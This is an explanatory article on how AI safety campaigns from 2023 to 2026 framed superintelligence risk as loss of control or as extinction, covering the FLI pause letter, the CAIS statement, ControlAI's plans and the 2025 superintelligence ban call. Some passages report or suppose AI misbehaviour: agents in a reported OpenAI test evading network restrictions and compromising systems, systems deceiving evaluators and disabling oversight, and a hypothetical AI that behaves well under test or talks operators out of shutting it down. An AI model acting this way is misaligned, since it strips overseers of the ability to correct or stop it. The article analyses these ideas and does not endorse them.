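# Control as a slogan in AI safety campaigns, 2023–2026

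## What are these campaigns about, and which words could they choose from?

Since 2023, a loose collection of charities, pressure groups and protest movements has tried to persuade governments to restrict the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them oppose the development of superintelligence rather than AI in general. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and many leading AI companies aim to build it in the coming decade. This definition follows the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on such systems until developers can build them safely and controllably. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

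There are several ways to explain to the public why superintelligence might be dangerous. AI researchers often speak of alignment, which concerns the goals a system pursues. Loss of control concerns whether people can still intervene. Extinction is a claim about the final outcome.

Suppose a family gets into a driverless minibus and asks for the fastest way to the airport. The minibus cuts across a school playground because the instruction mentioned only speed. This is a failure of alignment. When the father presses the stop button, nothing happens and the doors stay locked, so the family has lost control. If the minibus then goes off a bridge with everyone on board, that is the equivalent of extinction.

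The three don't always occur together. A minibus with a terrible route and a working stop button is misaligned, but engineers would still call it controllable, because people can reliably direct, correct and stop it. A minibus with a broken stop button might, with luck, drive to the departures hall exactly as asked. A bridge can also collapse under a sound minibus, so passengers can't infer the cause of a fall from a warning that they might fall.

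### What the terms mean to specialists

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail without anybody meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that a large group of experts wrote for governments, describes two common ways this happens. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at giving right answers. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

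The worry is that a highly capable AI system with a wrong goal might give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown, because being corrected would interfere with that goal. If it succeeded, the result would be loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more strictly than everyday usage does, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy them somewhere with enough access to do damage, such as an energy grid or a cloud computing platform. Misalignment is the most discussed source of that tendency, but a person could also instruct a system to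 escape control.

Specialists disagree about what counts as loss of control. In its section on the subject, the report deals with active cases, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also counts passive cases, in which people hand over control voluntarily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it. The same paper criticizes much of the research on losing control for not defining control. Campaigners who adopted the word were therefore using one whose meaning experts still disputed, which arguably left them a good deal of room to interpret it.

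Some experts find it plausible that loss of control could end with the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Others think this implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not enough for loss of control. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, in July 2026 AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a warning. It was serious, but it doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, because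 people were able to step in.

Two labels are useful for what campaigners did with these ideas. Control wording presents the danger as humans losing control of AI, or the goal as keeping it. Extinction wording says that AI could kill everyone or end humanity. A petition by the campaign group Ekō, Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), is a pure specimen of control wording. It opens with the claim that "Every powerful technology in history has had an off-switch" and goes on to the shutdown protocols of nuclear plants, the manual overrides of aeroplanes and the test button on a smoke detector. Nobody dies in it. (Ekō also asserts that companies are deliberately designing some systems to resist being stopped, which is campaign language and no evidence about any actual system.)

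Campaigners who demand human control are making a political demand about who stays in charge. "AI control" is also the name of a technical research programme in which researchers design monitoring and restrictions to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

### The two texts of 2023

Both kinds of wording had a model text by the middle of 2023, and the two appeared about ten weeks apart.

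The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check and which would have to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for government measures, among them new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and rules on liability for harm.

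The Future of Life Institute seems to have thought that readers took its open letter to be more sweeping than it was. Nine days after the letter, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. They also suggested that a pause could cover any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, which would make "more powerful than GPT-4" measurable.

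The letter's best-known passage contains four questions. The first three are whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. The last is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

The body of the letter mentions control three times, and something different is out of control each time. The companies are in an "out-of-control race", not even the machines' creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, and the fourth question is about losing control of civilization as a whole. The next sentence says such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", which offers an argument about democracy to readers who care little about rogue machines. Alignment appears once, as an adjective in a list of eight qualities that AI systems should have. The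 word "extinction" does not appear, although the question about minds that replace us comes close to the idea.

Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent computer scientists in the field, and with the heads of several non-profit groups. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, gives 29 March as the day he and hundreds of others signed. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The early lists are not fully reliable, because somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release and others added the names of people who had never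 signed, whether as a prank or with worse intent. The Future of Life Institute said that it had then tightened its checks, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list.

The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention control or alignment, explain how extinction would come about, or propose a policy. According to a short preamble, the statement was kept brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and it was meant to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared the concern. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more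 than twice as long as the statement.

The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and with the heads of companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

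Bengio, Russell and several other academics signed both texts, so the two vocabularies never belonged to separate camps. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who head AI companies, signed the statement about extinction, but none of them is among the prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute listed under the letter. This is unsurprising, since the letter called for them to stop work for six months and the statement made no specific demand. Because the more frightening word came with the milder request in 2023, signatures alone don't show which wording people preferred.

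The Center for AI Safety later wrote in its newsletter that its own statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risks, while the pause letter called for a specific policy within a clear time frame. The same newsletter presents the 2025 superintelligence statement as building on both. The preamble to that statement lists loss of control and human extinction among its concerns.

Other campaigners combined extinction and control wording from early on. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI used both in the title *Taking control: Policies to address extinction risks from advanced AI*. The Center for AI Safety, which had supplied the model sentence for extinction wording, is supporting a campaign in 2026 that uses control wording. It has promised to deliver the signatures for Team Human, a group of YouTube creators who ask people to help "keep humans in control of AI".

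### The main campaigns, 2023 to late 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- October 2023: ControlAI puts policy proposals to governments ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, in a paper now available in a later version as Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute launches the superintelligence statement, which more than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the launch in its newsletter.
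- February 2026: more than 300 people march through London, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, to demand that company heads back a pause.
- March 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appears, a call for "keeping humans in charge" with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI among its endorsers. By mid-September it had more than a million signatures, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, whose headline is more generous than its text.
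- July 2026: employees of AI companies ask the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) counted 1,386 of them on 6 October.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel in Britain, propose bills to ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported.
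- Autumn 2026: Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* collects signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements.
- 14 November 2026: about 150 people rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco for a treaty between the United States and China. The organiser, Stop The AI Race, had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*.
- November 2026: Pause AI UK leads hundreds of people through London to demand a pause.
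- November 2026: demonstrators outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco chant "What's our goal? Human control", as reported in Africanews' *US* (2026).

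## How did ControlAI build its campaigns around the word control?

ControlAI put its demand in its name. Andrea Miotti founded the organisation in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it operates in Britain as a non-profit company and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), a kind of non-profit that may lobby. Miotti (2026) puts the team at fewer than 15 people.

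The name ControlAI reads as an instruction, but it doesn't specify who should control what. The organisation has used it to mean both that people must be able to stop a machine and that governments must restrain the companies that build it. Its tagline is about people in general, and the page inviting supporters to its Discord chat group describes them as a community "fighting to keep humanity in control".

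ControlAI kept the word "control" in its name but used other words in the titles of its campaigns on scaling, foundation models and deepfakes. *ControlAI Past Campaigns*, the reference site Longterm Wiki's copy of the group's campaign list from March 2026, lists a first campaign "to prevent" something and two more "against" something. The campaigns asked governments for refusals, regulation or bans.

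### Three campaigns in nine months

ControlAI first campaigned against Responsible Scaling Policies. Under such a policy, a company tests its AI systems for dangerous abilities while it continues to build larger and more autonomous ones, which the industry calls scaling. Anthropic had published one, and the Bletchley summit's discussion topics included the idea under a similar name. ControlAI thought these policies allowed companies to continue without real limits, and it wanted the governments at the summit not to endorse them.

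ControlAI claims four achievements in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. It says that it made AI a front-page topic in Britain, reversed the endorsement (even the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked), and kept approval of scaling out of the communiqué, and that Sunak gave a speech recognising AI as a "major extinction risk".

The claim about Sunak's speech is the easiest to check. A reader who later went through the footnotes of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 policy plan, quoted Sunak as saying that "there is even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely". Sunak placed that risk among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". The reader counted this as acknowledging the danger, which seems fair, but "major" is ControlAI's word, and ControlAI left out Sunak's "most unlikely".

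A worse slip on the campaign page is ControlAI's claim that the major AI laboratories themselves admit to a 10–25% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, will wipe out humanity. In *Taking control*, the paper ControlAI published before the summit, Miotti attributes that range to one person, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was talking about a civilization-scale catastrophe rather than extinction specifically.

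ControlAI offers no evidence that its campaign caused governments' omissions from the communiqué. The group had also set a higher standard for the summit. Under the grading in Miotti's paper, a result was "adequate" only if governments agreed in principle to limit scaling and to require proof of safety before companies build very advanced systems. None of the four achievements is such an agreement.

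ControlAI's second campaign, in November and December 2023, concerned the European Union's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy had proposed at the last minute that the law regulate only applications of AI and let companies regulate their own foundation models, the general-purpose models that applications are built on. Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* confirms this. ControlAI asked the EU to keep foundation models inside the law. It argued that excluding them would be dangerous, and unfair to small firms, which would be liable for harms caused by models they had only bought access to.

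The exemption failed, and the final act has special rules for foundation models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. ControlAI says in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it "defeated" the exemption, but others also opposed it, so it's hard to say how much difference ControlAI made. Davies (2023) reported for Euronews on an open letter in which experts urged European governments not to let companies regulate themselves. Bareis, in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, describes a letter that experts sent to the German government on 28 November, warning of a "historic failure" if the law dropped foundation models. The signatories of Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*, who opposed reliance on voluntary codes, claimed the backing of nearly 240,000 Europeans.

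The third campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and was about deepfakes, which ControlAI defined as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) excluded satire and parody. Its *Campaign Statement* asked for legal liability at every stage, from producing deepfake technology to spreading the results.

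Deepfakes were an odd fit for an organisation worried about machines escaping human control, because a deepfake generator does what its user tells it to. Here "control" could only mean governments controlling a product.

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* claims the support of 64 British legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament that named the group, draft bills for Britain and the United States, and a global coalition that ControlAI "spearheaded". But Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says the institute launched the coalition, called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, in February 2024, and lists ControlAI as a supporting organisation alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and others. Both groups clearly worked on the campaign, but the two accounts differ on who led it.

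### The argument behind the name

ControlAI's policy papers are more ambitious than these campaigns. In *Taking control*, Miotti proposed sorting AI development by the amount of computing power it uses. Most projects would fall below a "danger threshold" and carry on as before. Above it, companies would have to convince a regulator that their system was safe. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 arithmetic operations for a training run, only a single international laboratory could build systems. Miotti described that limit as about the size of ChatGPT, so private companies would have had to stop at roughly the level they had already reached.

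The international laboratory would study how to control very powerful systems. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for officials to quickly halt a training run or withdraw a product. Miotti wanted governments to rehearse this, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The plan therefore involves two kinds of control, since researchers would try to control the machines while governments would control the companies. Miotti hoped most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but campaigners in 2026 are still asking for one.

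Miotti argued that a Responsible Scaling Policy lets a company continue until a test shows that its system is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show that their systems are safe. The paper's example is nuclear power, where American regulators set a limit of 0.1% on the added cancer risk for people who live near a reactor. Miotti suggested that AI developers might have to show that their systems are "safe, well-understood, and controllable", perhaps with evidence that a system can't deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

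Miotti admitted that experts don't know how to prove such things. If he is right, companies would formally be allowed into the middle tier, but none could enter it at least until somebody invented a method.

ControlAI's staff took the idea further in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*. The plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions stop those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to design AI that is safe from the start, so that people can have powerful AI "under human control". The plan treats predictability and controllability as prerequisites for safety, on the model of high-risk engineering. Taken together, the two papers contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

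1. In high-risk engineering, nobody can call a system safe unless engineers can predict and control what it does.
2. Nobody knows how to predict or control AI that is far more capable than people.
3. If such AI got out of control it could cause human extinction, so there would be no second attempt.
4. Governments should therefore prevent anyone from building it until the missing science exists.

The comparison with engineering has respectable support. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for years on assurance for critical systems, try to apply lessons from fields such as aircraft flight control to AI. But one of their main questions is how good a system has to be. Regulators certify aircraft knowing that a few will crash. If controllability comes in degrees, ControlAI needs to say how much is enough, and its papers set no standard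 for AI as definite as the nuclear limit on cancer risk.

Others accept the comparison but draw a different conclusion. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote in 2021 that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopted safety practices common in other professional engineering fields. On this view, good engineering lets developers keep building, whereas ControlAI uses the comparison to argue that they should stop.

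The claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is probably the least controversial part of the argument, since no such system exists. People disagree about what follows from it. Those who expect researchers to learn control by building slightly stronger systems and fixing what goes wrong will think that a 20-year ban removes the means of learning. Miotti answers that this method doesn't work when the first serious failure could be the last. His answer depends on the premise about extinction, which some experts reject. It also means that a ban lasting until superintelligence can be controlled will never end if control turns out to be impossible.

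The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, by a writer who had worked on modelling loss-of-control risk for the British government, describes "loss of control" as intuitive in the abstract but hard to pin down when analysed. Legislators can't enforce an intuition, so *A Narrow Path* turns it into four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs, break out of its environment or operate without bounds, and no AI's general intelligence may reach a superhuman level.

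Readers went after the conditions almost at once. A blogger, starship006 (2024), thought that they would be costly and the measures to enforce them unpopular. In the discussion under *A Narrow Path*, the authors replied to one critic that the rule against AI improving AI was narrower than it looked, because it covered only systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation and not code written by people. Another reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. A third worried that inspectors watching large data centres would miss improvements in algorithms. (Miotti had conceded in the earlier paper that better algorithms make systems more powerful at the same level of computing power, and that the thresholds would have to move.)

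The reader who checked the footnotes judged about half of the introduction's claims accurate as sourced. The introduction cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test to support the claim that AI can rival humanity. The reader thought the claim was likely true but that the article didn't support it.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

A plan for the whole world needs governments to adopt it, and in March 2025 ControlAI launched a campaign to persuade them. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two official steps, with a longer sequence behind them:

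1. Design the policies. ControlAI proposes that countries ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research, require companies to show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and license advanced AI development.
2. Inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position on those policies.
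3. Get individual countries to pass the policies into law.
4. Use those laws to build pressure for an international treaty.

Anybody can take part without ControlAI's permission, and the group encourages people to approach officials in their own countries. It had already tried the second step with British parliamentarians, and more than 20 gave public support in under three months. Miotti later described the end of the sequence in more detail, as a coalition of countries that would enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions, the way governments do against the spread of nuclear weapons.

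The plan's web page uses the word "control" throughout, from the subtitle, "Keeping Humanity in Control", to the closing appeal, which promises that people can "take back control of our future". British readers will recognise "take back control" as the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, although ControlAI doesn't mention it. Here the phrase refers to control of the future rather than of a machine, and it implies that the companies have taken that control away.

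ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* explains the reasons for this approach. The group wanted a plan that was strategic (it solves the whole problem), public, scalable (more people make it work better) and democratic, and it thought that existing plans met none of these criteria. Its example of an undemocratic plan is Open Philanthropy's. It accuses Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, of helping to concentrate control over AGI projects in a small group of trusted people. This is ControlAI's account of a rival, but it adds another sense of "control", which is power over the people who build AI.

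The passage on being public matters more for the choice of words. In it, ControlAI complains that for over a decade many people who believed in extinction risk spoke more mildly to the public than to insiders. One of its examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known technical paper that discusses accidents without mentioning extinction. ControlAI therefore can't consistently use "control" as a polite substitute for "extinction".

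ControlAI's harshest criticism of others also applies in part to its own plan. It faults METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, for finding a danger and then hoping that somebody else will act on it. ControlAI goes further than METR by saying what the law should contain and drafting bills, but the second step of its plan ends when an official takes a position. It then depends on legislators to pass the law and on other countries to follow.

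### What the lawmakers sign

The plan's main tool is a campaign statement, a short text for lawmakers to sign. More than 100 parliamentarians have signed the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is four sentences long.

The first sentence, on extinction, repeats the core of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and attributes it to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads. A member of parliament who signs it agrees that these people have said this, which is true, but need not say whether they are right.

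The second sentence is a reassurance that specialised AI, the kind that advances science and medicine, is good for growth, innovation and public services. This lets a lawmaker sign without seeming to oppose technology.

The third line is about security: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It is the boldest of the four lines because the signatory now makes the claim directly and says "would" rather than "could". It is also the least explained, since it omits the reason ControlAI gives elsewhere, that nobody knows how to control such systems.

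In the fourth sentence of the British statement, signatories ask the government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That is much less than ControlAI's own policy, a ban on superintelligence. The words "control" and "oversight" don't appear anywhere in the statement.

The later Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is bolder. It calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority, and its signatories ask Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". Ronald Reagan made the phrase "trust but verify" famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union. The British version mentions extinction in its first sentence, while the Canadian one mentions it in the middle, saying that experts have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This is looser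 than the British wording, since the 2023 statement did not equate the two risks.

The Canadian statement opens by defining superintelligent AI systems as ones that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". "Escape human oversight" is the closest either statement comes to the language of control. In early 2026, according to Miotti, a British supporter put the same definition into an amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

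This definition is peculiar because it describes what the systems might do to us rather than how capable they are. An AI that outperformed every human but stayed obedient would not count. The claim that follows, that superintelligent AI is not benign, is therefore almost true by definition. ControlAI also defines superintelligence in other ways. On the Direct Institutional Plan's page, it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and on the home page it is more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Because ControlAI is asking states to prohibit superintelligence, it will eventually have to choose one definition.

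The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is nearly a copy of the Canadian one. It refers to protecting Germans, but in one published version the next sentence still reads "Canada should negotiate", and the page invites members of the House of Lords to get in touch. At the time of Miotti's report in March 2026, ControlAI had one staff member in each country, which may explain the reused text.

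On the Canadian page, "control" appears only in the endorsements from experts. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 pause letter, says that the companies "don't know how to control it". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that superintelligence poses an extinction risk because nobody knows how to maintain control over AI vastly more capable than humans. This link between control and extinction risk is missing from the British statement.

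ControlAI arranged its home page in much the same way. In August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* opened with the risk of extinction, followed by a call to prohibit superintelligent AI. Lower on the page, it said that no method exists "to contain or control such a system". Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former British defence secretary, wrote in an endorsement further down that "Control must come first". Browne also signed the British statement, which does not use the word "control".

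## What does the call to ban superintelligence until it can be built "safely and controllably" ask for?

ControlAI's statements for British and Canadian lawmakers do not use the word "control", but the Future of Life Institute made the idea part of its demand in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and the public is also strongly in favour. Most of the argument about the prohibition concerns these two conditions.

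### Thirty words and a preamble

The call is thirty words long. It would prohibit developing superintelligence, so a company would break the rule by building one even if it kept the system in a laboratory and never sold it. The first sentence of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the ban as lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely", which would let companies build superintelligence before addressing its safety, though the article later quotes the actual condition. The text doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, when development begins, or what would happen to anyone who ignored it.

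"Controllably" is an awkward word to base a law on. The "it" in the call refers to development, so the adverb describes how the developers work. A dog breeder can keep complete control of a breeding programme and still produce a dog that nobody can handle. On the strictest reading, a company that could halt its project at any time would be developing superintelligence controllably, even if nobody could control the finished system.

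The institute evidently wants more than that. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release in a version dated March 2026, describes a ban that lasts until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". Here controllability is a property of the system, which is much harder to show. The release also loosens the statement's definition of superintelligence, from AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks to AI that does so on "most" of them. AI that outperformed all humans on two-thirds of cognitive tasks would meet only the release's definition.

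The call also requires scientists to agree that development "will" go safely, which is a forecast about what companies are going to do. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes the condition with "can" in place of "will". That version is easier to meet, because a safe method could exist while companies in a hurry ignored it.

Extinction appears only in the preamble, which begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring and then lists concerns that superintelligence has raised. These are economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", national security risks, and "even potential human extinction". A person who worries about jobs or civil liberties can therefore sign without taking a view on whether AI will kill anybody. The "control" in this list also seems to differ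 from the control in the first condition. It probably means people's control over their own lives, since it is listed with dignity and freedom.

Putting extinction at the end of a list didn't keep it there. The Daily Beast's headline made it the main news.

According to the preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. A senator who privately dislikes the race may keep quiet until it becomes obvious that others dislike it too. For that purpose, the list of names matters at least as much as the text.

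### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, which is probably right. The political figures include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The institute also counted seven former members of Congress from both parties. The religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Prince Harry, Meghan, Stephen Fry and Kate Bush also signed. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had each signed at least one of the 2023 texts, led the scientists.

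Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed the call. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, but the institute does not name them as signatories of this call in its release or newsletter.

The release quotes thirteen people, whose reasons vary widely. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the actor, complains about AI that will "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Robinson talks about human rights. Five speak of control in some form. Fry, for example, expects a power "that we could neither understand nor control", and Moore objects to machines "that nobody knows how to control". Only Russell and Mark Beall mention extinction. The institute chose the quotations, so they are better evidence of how it wanted to present the campaign than of what signatories believe. The institute also promoted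 a comment on the launch that began "'Controllable' is the key word there".

Most of the signatures came in the first ten days or so. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 on the day of the launch, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute was claiming over 15,000. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute's newsletter from about the end of October, gives the figure as almost 65,000. Nine months later, on 26 July 2026, the total was roughly a tenth higher at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō.

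### Why the builder would lose power too

Governments and companies want superintelligence largely because they expect it to make them powerful. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder and executive director, thinks it would do the opposite. He explained why in two long essays, the first published seven months before the statement. On that essay's website, he notes that the views are his own and not the institute's official position, although the two are compatible.

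*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) starts its argument from the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool adds to its owner's power because the owner still makes the decisions. The systems that worry Aguirre combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, so they could make the decisions themselves. He sees two ways power could move from people to such systems.

In one scenario, people hand control to AI. A chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers has to use one as well. The advice is consistently good, and after a while the executive simply approves it. In practice, the executive can't switch the adviser off, even though nobody has disobeyed an order, because the company would lose to competitors that kept theirs.

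In the other case, the system takes power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to interfere, so a capable agent has a reason to seek these things even if its goal is harmless. Aguirre adds that in some evaluations, AI systems have already deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight.

Much of Aguirre's argument is about speed. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. During the boss's one-hour lunch, the staff get through 100 hours of work, or two and a half working weeks. A superintelligence would also think in ways that its boss couldn't follow. Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do whatever the fern wanted, the fern would not be running it.

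Aguirre supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. Roughly, a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the controlled system has ways of varying. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because a controller may not need to control everything that varies. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house without tracking every molecule of air, since the householder cares about only one number. Aguirre could answer that a superintelligence, unlike air, might try to outwit its controller. He writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but acknowledges in a footnote that the formal results are not as thorough as proofs in pure mathematics. The fern illustrates the difficulty of control well but doesn't prove that control is impossible.

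In the second essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre defines "meaningful human control" as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British group Article 36 had earlier made the phrase central to the debate about autonomous weapons, where it referred to control over individual attacks.

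Aguirre also separates control from alignment more sharply than most campaigners do. ChatGPT will refuse to design a poison even if an OpenAI employee asks. People generally approve of the refusal, but a system that declines orders on its own judgement is not under control to that extent. By the same logic, a superintelligence that was perfectly aligned with human interests and ran the world very well would still not be under human control.

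Aguirre concludes from this that the race defeats its own purpose, because winning it would only decide "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, drew the implication that even if nobody died, humanity would find that it had unwittingly disempowered itself. Aguirre points out that governments would lose power along with everyone else, the Chinese Communist Party as much as the US government.

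Aguirre's argument is weakest for the period before superintelligence. He accepts that AI at roughly human level might be manageable, and that anyone who kept control of a very powerful system would threaten every rival. A government that believed him about superintelligence could still want to get as close to it as possible and stop just short. He replies that stopping there would be very hard, because competitors would keep pushing and the systems could improve themselves.

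### A developer with a perfect test record

To see how the first condition would work in practice, suppose a developer has built a system just short of superintelligence and wants permission to go further. It announces that the system obeyed the shutdown command in all 10,000 tests. Whether this is evidence of controllability depends on what "controllability" means.

If "controllable" means that people can stop the system, the tests are relevant but provide limited evidence. Ten thousand successes without a failure are consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a failure rate of up to about three in 10,000. At that rate, an operator who issued 100,000 shutdown commands a year might see 30 of them ignored. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave better when it detects a test. It also doesn't cover Aguirre's executive, who has a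 working off switch but would lose too much by using it. The developer also tested a weaker system than the one it wants permission to build.

A stricter reading is that people can correct the system by changing its goals or overriding its decisions while it runs. The developer's record covers only one kind of correction. Computer scientists call a system corrigible if it accepts this sort of intervention. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds that a corrigible system must follow the overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. An AI that obeyed every shutdown command but talked its operators out of giving one whenever it mattered would get a perfect score in the developer's tests and still fail this requirement.

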